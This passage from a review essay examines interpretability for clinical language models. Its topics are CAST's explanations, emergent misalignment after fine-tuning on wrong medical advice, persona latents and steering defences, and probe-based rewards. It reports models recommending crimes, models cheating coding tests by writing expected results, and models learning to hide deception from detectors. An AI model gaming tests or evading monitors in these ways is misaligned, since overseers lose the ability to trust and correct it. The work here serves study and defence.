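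The labelling prompt may have caused this mistake. It requires five medical search terms for every latent, including formatting latents. For those, it instructs Gemini to use whatever medical context is visible. The researchers use the terms to look up a diagnosis code, so a latent can get one without representing a diagnosis.

Other latents on the list look odd too. The highest score for raising the risk, 0.21, belongs to a latent for a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding. One of the latents that lowers the risk responds to the heading "major surgical or invasive procedure", which is also part of the template. The attribution scores show which labels most need checking, but somebody with medical training has to do the checking, and no clinician reviewed the labels in this study.

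Clinicians could also misread the list if several latents share one concept. *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* describes this problem in models that read medical images and reports. It may also occur in ClinicalBERT, where two TopK latents respond to independent walking, with scores of −0.20 and −0.19. Someone who looked at only one would underestimate how much the model relies on mobility.

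### Moving to another hospital

Mu and Chen present CAST as a response to models that do well on familiar notes but fail after deployment. The natural test would be to use notes from a different hospital with different templates, but MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from Beth Israel Deaconess. Mu and Chen acknowledge that CAST still needs testing elsewhere.

The researchers tested the models trained on MIMIC-IV on 42,548 older notes from MIMIC-III, which had different templates and came from a different version of the record system. If ordinary fine-tuning had taught the models shortcuts from the newer templates, CAST's advantage should have grown on the older notes. Instead, in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, layer and SAE design, CAST's AUROC relative to ordinary fine-tuning was worse on MIMIC-III than on MIMIC-IV. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11 with TopK, the gain fell from 0.026 to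 0.016. At layer 8, all three Longformer versions again did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

The paper emphasises the improvements in F1 and risk estimates on MIMIC-III, but these have the same threshold and rescaling problems as before. MIMIC-III also isn't a fully independent test. It covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV starts in about 2009, so some hospital stays may be in both the training and test data. The SAEs were also trained on notes from both datasets.

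*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) tested mortality predictions across hospitals, using 5,000 patients from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals, without retraining for the new data. A classifier on SAE latents had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.880 for one on the full activations and 0.827 for a simpler baseline. The model reads sequences of clinical events instead of written notes, so these results don't show whether CAST can ignore templates. Only 28 Black patients and 10 Hispanic patients died, too few to tell whether the predictions worked equally well for both groups.

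Researchers could also test CAST without a second hospital by planting a shortcut. They could add a row of dashes to most of the training notes for patients who died, fine-tune one model normally and another with CAST, then reverse the pattern in the test notes. If CAST works as intended, the CAST model should lose much less accuracy than the other. Dashes are easy to delete from the text, so a more useful test would plant an artefact that is hard to delete, such as a ward's habitual wording.

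## Bad medical advice and the behaviour it spreads

Template headings and similar artefacts, which CAST tries to suppress, mislead a model within its own field. Fine-tuning on bad examples can also change how a model behaves outside that field. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code and recommended crimes.

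Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. Fine-tuning on insecure code caused it, but the effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and what the answers implied about the writer's intentions seems to matter too.

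In the usual test, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it is harmless and well meant) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The result depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions but only 6 per cent on a set of 48, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

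### Wrong advice in eight fields

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that bad health advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. An obviously wrong health answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail and mistakes that were harder to spot.

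The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 prompts. They used a stricter definition of misalignment, which required malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the correct answers didn't. One model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Ten of the 44 prompts were about health, so some of the health model's bad answers may have resembled its training data. But models trained on wrong advice in other fields were misaligned to a similar degree.

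Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This is worrying for medicine because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors. However, the scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

The team also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it became broadly misaligned even though it wasn't trained to copy bad answers. In their written reasoning, some of the models trained this way referred to a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

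### The toxic persona latent

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the model's middle layer. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation increased. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.

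The strongest latent responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent, and they call a latent that represents a character with consistent traits a persona feature. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

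This suggests an explanation for why fine-tuning a model on one subject changes its behaviour on others. During its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them malicious. To predict 6,000 pieces of bad health advice, it could learn 6,000 separate errors, or it could imitate one careless or malicious kind of writer more strongly, which makes all the bad answers more likely at once. The second change would also affect what the model writes about money and politics.

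The toxic persona latent doesn't represent medical error, though. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual mistakes, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent did produce factual mistakes. Suppressing only the toxic persona latent could therefore make a model polite without stopping it from giving incorrect medical advice, such as the wrong dose.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and added a random control. After training on subtly harmful medical advice, the models gave misaligned answers 21 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 per cent after training on good medical advice. The researchers selected 25 to 39 latents per model, mainly by reading their descriptions, and about one in five of these latents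 caused misalignment when steered.

They also steered with 50 random latents per model, drawn from those whose activation had increased the most. In the three models for which they report averages, the selected latents caused an average of 2.2 to 4.6 per cent misalignment at their best strengths, and the random ones at most 0.2 per cent. Reading the descriptions therefore helped to find latents that cause misalignment, though most of the selected ones had little effect. Steering also reduced misalignment in the medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent, when they strengthened a latent related to the assistant's role.

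### Open models trained on bad medical advice

Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o's activations, so many of them use the open models that Turner and colleagues released in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). One of their training sets contains 7,049 harmful answers to health questions, with a matching set of good answers. According to Wang and colleagues, some of these models, with only 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of their answers were coherent. The misalignment also appeared in a model with half a billion parameters, and with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix, so a very simple change can be enough to cause it.

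*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compares four training sets on Qwen2.5-32B. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice led to the most misaligned answers (21.7 per cent), followed by risky financial advice (13.9 per cent), dangerous advice about extreme sports (6.4 per cent) and insecure code (almost none). The sports advice was rated the most openly harmful, so open harmfulness doesn't explain this order. Each figure is the average of only two training runs, one starting from the base version of Qwen and one from the instruction-tuned version.

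The training method also mattered. On insecure code, low-rank LoRA caused 3.4 per cent misalignment and full fine-tuning only 0.3 per cent, so a smaller change to the weights is not necessarily safer. This matters for hospitals, which are more likely to use LoRA because it needs less computing power.

### Restoring a model with correct data

A small amount of correct data can reverse much of the damage. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps of four examples each. (They report a total of 120 examples, but 35 × 4 is 140.) Misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent when the examples were secure code and to 0.5 per cent when they were correct health advice, even though the original fault had nothing to do with health.

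The narrow fault was harder to remove. After longer retraining, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers didn't test for the medical equivalent, which would be a model that stops recommending crimes after extra training on good general answers but still gives bad health advice.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

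It would be better to prevent the damage than to repair it. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the usual way, so that it becomes misaligned.
2. Look for the main directions in which its activations differ from the original model's, using either principal component analysis (a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most) or an SAE.
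3. Read the text that activates each direction most strongly, and select the directions that represent unwanted concepts.
4. Return to the original model and fine-tune it again while removing those directions from the activations.
5. Stop removing them once training ends, and use the model normally.

Step 4 uses a projection. For one direction u of length 1, it is:

x′ = x − (x · u)u

If x is (3, 1) and u is (0.8, 0.6), then x · u is 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to u and so has no component in that direction. While the projection is in place, making the unwanted concept stronger can't improve the model's predictions, so training doesn't favour it.

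Using directions from principal component analysis, the method cut the rate of misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B, according to Drake and Eberstadt's summary. Casademunt and colleagues report that performance on the training task didn't suffer. These results are for code, not medical advice. Like CircuitLoRA, the method requires two rounds of fine-tuning, and somebody has to interpret the directions correctly.

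### Steering towards the unwanted trait

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues take an approach that sounds backwards, which is to add the unwanted trait while the model trains. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested it independently. The first step is to calculate a persona vector. The model answers the same questions after a system prompt that tells it to be evil and after one that tells it to be helpful, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

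e = h̄_evil − h̄_helpful

During fine-tuning, the developer adds this vector to the activation at one layer, with a strength of α:

h′ = h + αe

Suppose wrong medical answers are easiest to predict when the activation has a strength of 3 along the evil direction, and the original model has a strength of 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to supply the missing 3. If the developer instead adds a vector that supplies it during training, the weights don't need to change in that way, and removing the vector afterwards returns the strength to 0. Chen and colleagues call this method preventative steering.

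By the same reasoning, subtracting the vector during training should increase misalignment, because the weights would have to supply 6 to reach 3. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and found that subtracting the persona vector raised misalignment from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent on average over three training runs. Random vectors of the same length gave 15.5 to 19.4 per cent, so the increase depended on the persona direction. A projection avoids this problem because it keeps the strength at zero however the weights change.

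Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with simpler methods. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on subtly harmful medical advice, in per cent:

| Protection during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 11.2 | 51.7 |
| Preventative steering | 0.2 | 1.9 | 29.7 |
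| Penalty for departing from the original model's predictions | 1.6 | 0.5 | 35.8 |
| System prompt describing the model as evil | 9.8 | 4.8 | 52.5 |
| 5 per cent random harmless examples | 4.4 | 13.3 | 52.0 |
| 5 per cent selected harmless examples | 1.5 | 10.6 | 52.4 |

Preventative steering almost eliminated broad misalignment, but the model also learned less of the narrow behaviour in the training data. Adding selected harmless examples reduced broad misalignment nearly as much and left the narrow behaviour intact. The researchers chose examples whose answers an aligned model predicted well and deliberately misaligned models predicted badly. This method requires a few misaligned models for comparison, but no access to activations. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

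The last column is difficult to interpret because the researchers use harmful medical answers as a stand-in for a skill that a customer legitimately wants to teach. They count it as a success if the model still learns to give those answers, but a hospital would prefer the lower number. The tests on harmless tasks are more relevant to an honest developer. Preventative steering didn't reduce performance when the model learned from examples to answer questions in Faroese or to do algebra with redefined symbols, but the penalty for departing from the original model stopped it from learning the redefined symbols at all.

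Preventative steering failed with reinforcement learning. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems normally raised its accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent, but with the evil vector at the strength used in the medical experiment, accuracy fell to 38 per cent. One likely cause is that a model learns from its own attempts in reinforcement learning, and the vector made those attempts worse.

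### Projecting out activations and gradients

Concept ablation needs a misaligned model to find its directions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found such directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model wrote an answer, then read it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four fields. These overlapped far more between fields than random directions would, which suggests that the original model already had a general representation of a reckless speaker.

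A set of directions like this forms a subspace. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting the persona subspace out of its activations, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7 to 0 per cent. Projecting out a random subspace with the same number of directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent.

In a separate experiment, Nadaf projected the same subspace out of the weight gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. This had almost no effect. The rate was 26.6 per cent with the projection and 26.7 per cent without it.

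The difference makes sense given where each projection acts. Projecting activations removes the persona at the chosen layers, whichever weights produced it. Projecting the gradient only stops certain matrices from learning to write more of the persona directly into the residual stream. The original model already has components that can write the persona, and training could activate them indirectly. For example, an early layer could learn to write a signal in an unrelated direction, and an existing neuron in a later layer could respond by writing in the persona direction. The persona would then become active even though no weight had changed along that direction. Nadaf's similar explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights in directions that don't match the ones where the persona appears in the activations.

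The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the activation experiment trained seven types of matrix and the gradient experiment only two. This is why each has its own baseline. The random subspace is also a weak control, because four random directions out of 5,120 probably carry very little of the model's activity, and removing them would hardly disturb it. Nadaf didn't test a random subspace that the model uses as much as it uses the persona subspace.

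More seriously, the narrow behaviour also disappeared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's tendency to give the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. With the gradient projection it was still 0.819. The projection that worked may have stopped the model from learning anything from the bad examples. Nadaf set a limit in advance on how much of the narrow behaviour could be lost, and reports that the method failed this test badly.

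The broad behaviour may be easier to separate from the narrow one in code than in medical advice. Kaczér and colleagues found that, with preventative steering, a model trained on insecure code kept nearly all of its narrow behaviour (51.3 per cent, against 51.6 without steering), whereas one trained on bad medical advice lost over two-fifths of it. This may be because programmers can write insecure code by mistake, while giving reckless medical advice is itself an example of the broader recklessness.

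The timing of the projection matters too. When Nadaf applied it only after training, as the misaligned model generated its answers, it removed about 36 per cent of the misalignment. Three attempts to remove the persona by editing the trained weights failed.

### Asking a model whether it is misaligned

A developer could try to detect the problem by asking the model to describe itself. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and had each model choose which of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, it resembled more. The models trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned system in at least 96 per cent of trials.

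The models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always chose the aligned system, although they also behaved harmfully. The worst of the legal model's ten answers to each question was harmful for 92 per cent of the 350 questions. These models also tended to reject their own harmful answers when asked which of two answers they would be more likely to give.

The medical model's self-description was therefore accurate, but self-description may not be a reliable test for medical models in general. The three datasets that produced accurate self-descriptions all come from Turner and colleagues, and the other three come from other teams, so accuracy could depend on how each team wrote its data rather than on the field. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with the subtler medical dataset that Kaczér and colleagues used, which comes from the same team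 as the legal and security data.

### Personas in pretraining text

If a model has these personas before fine-tuning, it probably learned them from its pretraining text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 persona latents. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic writing on many subjects. The companies haven't published the models' pretraining data, so the researchers used an open collection instead. The model also didn't necessarily learn a latent from the documents that activate it.

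The researchers then tried to cause misalignment by fine-tuning on the documents themselves. When they lightly edited the documents to turn them into answers, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, and in that case 32 per cent of the model's answers were incoherent. When they instead had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the documents, the rate reached 10.8 per cent, with only 5 per cent incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents had a weaker effect, so both the subject and the form of the text seem to matter.

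Hospital notes are also human-written and don't look like a conversation with an assistant. These results suggest that errors in raw notes may be less likely to cause emergent misalignment than errors in the synthetic questions and answers that many developers use to train medical models. But none of the documents tested were clinical notes, and it isn't clear whether the question-and-answer format or the language model's writing style made the difference.

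### Training against what the model believes

Training data can cause misalignment without being harmful in itself. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 per cent after training on the worst. The fine-tuned model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but it still assigned a higher probability to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that this conflict between what a model states and what it internally treats as true causes the misalignment.

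They also taught the model false versions of 12 news events, using two datasets. Answers in the first asserted the false version, while answers in the second described a coherent world in which it was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. The researchers used a probe for truthfulness to measure how strongly each model still favoured the true version. For models trained on the first dataset, this measure correlated closely with misalignment (0.96, excluding one outlier about Pluto). The evidence for the explanation is still only a correlation, and the two datasets also differ in wording, which could affect the model in other ways.

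This could matter when a guideline changes. A model that learned an old first-line treatment may react to the correct new one as if it were false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only false updates, so their results don't show whether true ones have the same effect. They also used only LoRA, so the result may not hold for facts planted by editing weights. Until someone tests true updates, it seems sensible to include the trial results and reasons behind a new guideline in the training data, instead of only repeating the new recommendation. The developer can then use multiple-choice questions to check whether the model still prefers the old treatment.

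The same study tested whether persona vectors can flag bad data before training. Chen and colleagues had proposed inspecting a dataset if its answers lie much further along a persona vector than the model's own answers to the same questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead compared each false dataset with a matching true one. The false datasets scored higher for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors detected falsehood. But the two ways of teaching a false event scored similarly, although one caused more misalignment.

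Ordinary content filters flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the false-event data, but 76 to 99 per cent of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Developers can therefore catch the worst medical data without persona vectors. The vectors are more useful for data that looks harmless but is false, though a low score doesn't prove that the data is safe.

### What an honest developer can infer

Most of these experiments used training data in which every answer was deliberately wrong. A medical dataset made in good faith is mostly correct, and its errors come from outdated guidelines, copying mistakes and disagreements between doctors. Wang and colleagues varied the share of subtly wrong answers in a set of 6,000 health answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent were wrong. The toxic persona latent became more active at 5 per cent, when behavioural tests still detected no misalignment.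 Few carefully checked datasets would be a quarter wrong, but an automatically generated one could come close to 5 per cent.

Neither number is a safe limit, because the researchers tested only a few mixtures on one model, and the wrong answers came from a model that had been told to make mistakes. Like the insecure code in the security course, accidental errors may imply less about the writer's intentions and so cause less misalignment. Nobody has yet tested this with real clinical errors, but a hospital could by training one model on its uncorrected data and another on the corrected version.

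Emergent misalignment can also serve as a warning. If a medical model starts giving malicious answers about money, the developer has a good reason to inspect the training data. Preventative steering removes most of that warning, yet in the experiment by Kaczér and colleagues the model trained this way still gave harmful answers to 30 per cent of the medical questions. Because a model can pass every general test for misalignment and still be dangerous to patients, it makes more sense to check the medical answers first and use these methods as an additional safeguard.

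## Using internal signals as training rewards

Training can use a model's internal signals to reward it for doing a task well, as well as to prevent emergent misalignment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. The facts in a long medical answer are harder to check because somebody has to look each one up.

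In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid most of that work by using probes to supply the reward. They used their method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), to reduce hallucinations, or invented facts, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. The researchers all work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability work and therefore has a commercial interest in the result. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with two Goodfire staff members, the company has large corporate customers and recently raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. No one outside Goodfire appears to have reproduced the result so far.

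### Finding and labelling claims

The questions came from LongFact++, a dataset of about 20,000 prompts that call for long, factual answers on subjects such as biography, law and medicine. Gemma answered each training question four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, then picked out every checkable claim, about 65 per answer, and checked each one twice using web search. If the two verdicts differed, the researchers treated the claim as undecided. Of nearly 5 million claims, Gemini found 65 per cent supported and 23 per cent unsupported, which left 12 per cent undecided.

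Prasad and colleagues trained two probes on these labels. One reads the activations at layer 20 of Gemma's 48 layers and marks where each claim begins and ends. The other reads layers 20 and 30 across the whole claim and estimates the probability that it is false, with an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. Both are small neural networks, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

When the estimate reaches 0.7, the researchers show Gemma the claim and ask it to keep, correct or withdraw it. One answer about cardiac arrest gave an invented car crash at a particular motorway exit as an example of severe bleeding. The trained model's correction removed the crash and named internal bleeding and dehydration as typical causes of low blood volume.

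Gemini also graded about 660,000 of the original Gemma's attempts to correct or withdraw false claims. Only 15 per cent of the corrections fixed the error, while 69 per cent of the withdrawals identified the right mistake. The researchers trained two more probes to predict these grades, one for corrections and one for withdrawals.

### From probe score to reward

The grading probes supply the main part of the reward:

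reward for a correction = p

reward for a withdrawal = 0.65 × (p − λ)

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the attempt succeeded. The researchers limit p in the first formula, and p − λ in the second, to between 0.1 and 0.95. If p is 0.8 and λ is 0.1, a correction earns a reward of 0.8 and a withdrawal earns 0.455. Withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, so the model could learn to withdraw everything if both earned the same reward. During training, λ rises when withdrawals make up more than 40 per cent of the attempts and falls when they make up less.

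A frozen copy of the original Gemma also checks whether each attempt is readable and specific. Vague attempts receive no reward, and unreadable ones receive a reward of −0.2.

During training, the probes read this frozen copy's activations as it processes text the trained model wrote. The probes don't read the trained model's own activations, so that model can increase its reward only by changing what it writes.

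Gemma may make a claim even when its activations contain evidence that the claim is false. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web summary of the paper, gives some possible reasons. The model may fail to identify the task as one that calls for facts rather than fiction, or earlier training may have rewarded making things up confidently. The part of the model that checks a fact may also have little influence on the part that writes it.

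### What the 58 per cent includes

Goodfire's headline result is a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations on 999 test questions. It depends on running the probes while the trained model writes. When they flag a claim, the model produces 32 possible responses, a majority vote decides whether to correct or withdraw, and the grading probe chooses the best response of that type. The system inserts this response into the answer and the model continues from there. These are the average numbers of false claims per answer, calculated from the paper's full results:

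| Setup | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained Gemma without inserted responses | 15.8 |
| Trained Gemma with inserted responses | 9.6 |
| The same, without the claims it fixed or withdrew and with the true claims it wrongly changed | 7.4 |

The change to the weights alone reduces false claims by only 10 per cent. A hospital that used the trained model without the probes would still get almost 16 false claims in a typical long answer. The largest part of the improvement comes from inserting the responses, perhaps because the model stops building on earlier mistakes or becomes more cautious.

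The probes also caught only 56 per cent of the false claims, and the model failed to resolve 42 per cent of the ones they caught.

The paper's full results also show that the probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer, and that the trained model almost never kept these claims. Before training, Gemma had kept 29 to 44 per cent of them. The reward rules probably explain the change, because they do not reward the model for defending a correct claim. In a medical answer, the model could withdraw a correct dose.

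Other off-target effects were small. The trained model made about as many claims as before, 63.4 per answer against 63.6, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Gemini rated its answers above the original model's in 50.9 per cent of comparisons. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest fall was 2 points, on a test of general knowledge. The mathematics scores are less reassuring, because the researchers measured 23.3 per cent for the original Gemma on a test where Google reports 83.8. Their setup probably marked many correct answers wrong and could have hidden a decline in mathematical ability.

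In about 3 per cent of answers, the inserted responses disrupted the text. In one answer about a real Supreme Court case, the model incorrectly wrote that it had no information about the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written.

### Other sources of reward

Reinforcement learning reduced false claims further than the probes did without it. With the same probes and inserted responses, the original Gemma made 31 per cent fewer false claims. Fine-tuning it on the graded corrections and withdrawals raised the reduction to 39 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for RLFR using one response per claim. The researchers tested the fine-tuned version with only one random seed, but the gap is large.

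The researchers also asked Gemma to score its own responses from 1 to 10. When they used these scores to choose the best of 256 responses from the untrained model, 22 per cent of the flagged false claims were fixed or correctly withdrawn, compared with 34 per cent when they used the probes. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own scores made it hallucinate more, but they didn't repeat this experiment with the final method.

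Nobody trained a model on rewards directly from Gemini, because of the cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate at least $344,064 for web searches over 300 training steps, about 90 times the $3,818 they spent on computing rewards with the probes. The $3,818 excludes the labels used to train the probes, which would have cost roughly $60,000 at the same price per request. Including them makes the saving on a single run closer to sixfold, though further runs could reuse the labels.

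A more important missing comparison is with an ordinary reward model, a language model trained to score text. RLFR's reward is also just a score for a piece of text, because the probes read a frozen copy of the model. Comparing RLFR with a reward model trained on the same labels would show whether reading the middle layers has any advantage.

Another weakness in the evaluation is that Gemini both produced the training labels and graded the final answers, so its systematic mistakes could count as successes. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often Gemini was wrong.

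### Adjusting latents or inspecting the data

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses reinforcement learning without changing the model's weights. It trains a small adapter that uses the activation at one layer to select which SAE latents to strengthen or weaken. The adapter is trained on preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better. The adapter reduced the preference loss more than a fixed steering vector did, presumably because it can make a different adjustment for each token.

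This design makes monitoring easier. For any text, the layers before the adapter produce the same activations as in the original model, so existing probes on those layers still work. A developer can also list the latents that the adapter changes, although the list is only as reliable as the latents' labels.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), also from a team that includes Goodfire staff, starts earlier, by inspecting the preference data. It uses SAE latents and statistical tests to find concepts that are more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. The developer then decides which of these the model should learn. On Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, the method pointed to a safety problem, and models trained on the data did become easier to jailbreak.

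They explain the effect of an unwanted concept with a standard result about reinforcement learning. If β sets the penalty for departing from the original model, the best possible trained model gives answer y to question x with a probability proportional to:

original probability × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose two medical answers are equally accurate and equally likely before training, but one sounds more confident and raters prefer it by 0.5 points of reward. With β at 0.25, the confident answer becomes exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The developer can remove this incentive by measuring confidence with a probe or latent and subtracting it from the reward:

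r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y)

Here, s is the measured confidence, and λ sets how much of it to subtract. If the subtraction removes exactly the extra 0.5, the two answers stay equally likely. But the argument assumes the concepts are independent. Doctors are sometimes right to be confident, and this correction would also discourage justified confidence.

The developer can also filter out the affected data, steer towards the unwanted concept during training, or ask for the concept in the training prompt. The last two follow the logic of preventative steering.

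To test all four methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5 per cent of the training prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The methods substantially reduced the traits, though filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits. The researchers already knew which traits to look for, so the experiment did not test how well the methods find unknown problems.

### Does training spoil the detector?

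The main objection to using internal signals in training, which critics call "the most forbidden technique", is that the model may learn to satisfy the detector without improving. If a developer trains a model against a lie detector until the detector stops flagging lies, the model may have become honest, or it may lie in a way that the detector misses. The developer could no longer use the detector to tell which had happened.

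Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* replies to this objection as part of a larger proposal. The company wants to use interpretability to see what each training example would teach a model, then let the developer choose which lessons to keep. Its toy example is mathematics solutions written in pirate speech. To separate the lessons, Goodfire scores each latent much as CAST does to explain a prediction. The developer could then have the model learn the mathematics without the pirate speech.

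The essay says that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns them another way. This fits the failure of Nadaf's gradient projection. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop", which means avoiding methods that directly oppose what the model would learn from the gradient. The essay says suitable algorithms exist but doesn't give one for the pirate example or report results.

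Goodfire's main answer to the concern about detectors is to run the probes on the frozen copy. It also says the probes still work on the trained model. Using the grading probes to select among 32 responses led to 55.5 per cent of the flagged false claims being fixed or correctly withdrawn with the frozen copy's activations, and 55.3 per cent with the trained model's. For future work, Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, and keeping different, more thorough tools for testing.

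A commenter on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objects that choosing among parts of the gradient is safe only if the developer understands all of them. Otherwise, the commenter argues, unwanted behaviour will move into the parts that nobody understands. Another critic, replying to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, stresses the need for a detector that is never used in training. This critic also expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody first proves that it hides bad behaviour.

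In the essay discussed here, one of the researchers behind concept ablation fine-tuning defends the research without claiming that the methods are safe. The researcher argues that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal signals are worse stand-ins than others. The researcher is more worried about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, because this could eventually leave the model with activations that no probe can read.

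The frozen copy addresses part of the objection because it stops the model from earning reward by changing its own activations. The model could still learn to write text that fools the copy, but Gemini's grades improved too, which is evidence against this. With no selection among several responses, the share of flagged false claims that the model fixed or correctly withdrew rose from 17 to 52 per cent during training. However, the probes learned from Gemini's grades, so they could share its mistakes.

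Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most directly relevant to the dispute. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, they trained models against a deception detector on coding tasks where a model could cheat by writing the expected test results into its program. The models often learned to hide the deception instead of becoming honest, by changing either their activations or what they wrote. Extra constraints on training could prevent this.

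A probe can also fail without any pressure to evade it. In *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post about the same experiment, bigsnarfdude (2026) points out that the AUROC of some deception probes fell from 0.991 to 0.376 after ordinary training with no detector penalty. Using a frozen copy of the model would protect the reward from this drift, but it would not protect a monitor that reads the trained model.

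Training barely weakened Goodfire's monitor, which caught 62 per cent of false claims in the original Gemma and 61 per cent in the trained model when the system inserted no responses. But this was a mild test, because the reward never depended on avoiding detection. A harder test would use RLFR's frozen copy on the coding tasks, then check for cheating with newly trained probes and hidden program tests.

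### Labels for a medical version

RLFR's training data included 2,150 medical questions, and 249 of the 999 test questions were medical. The paper doesn't give a separate medical score, so the reduction could be much larger or smaller in medicine. The questions also test general knowledge rather than decisions about individual patients. Attempts to steer medical models away from false answers have failed, so even an accurate medical probe wouldn't guarantee success.

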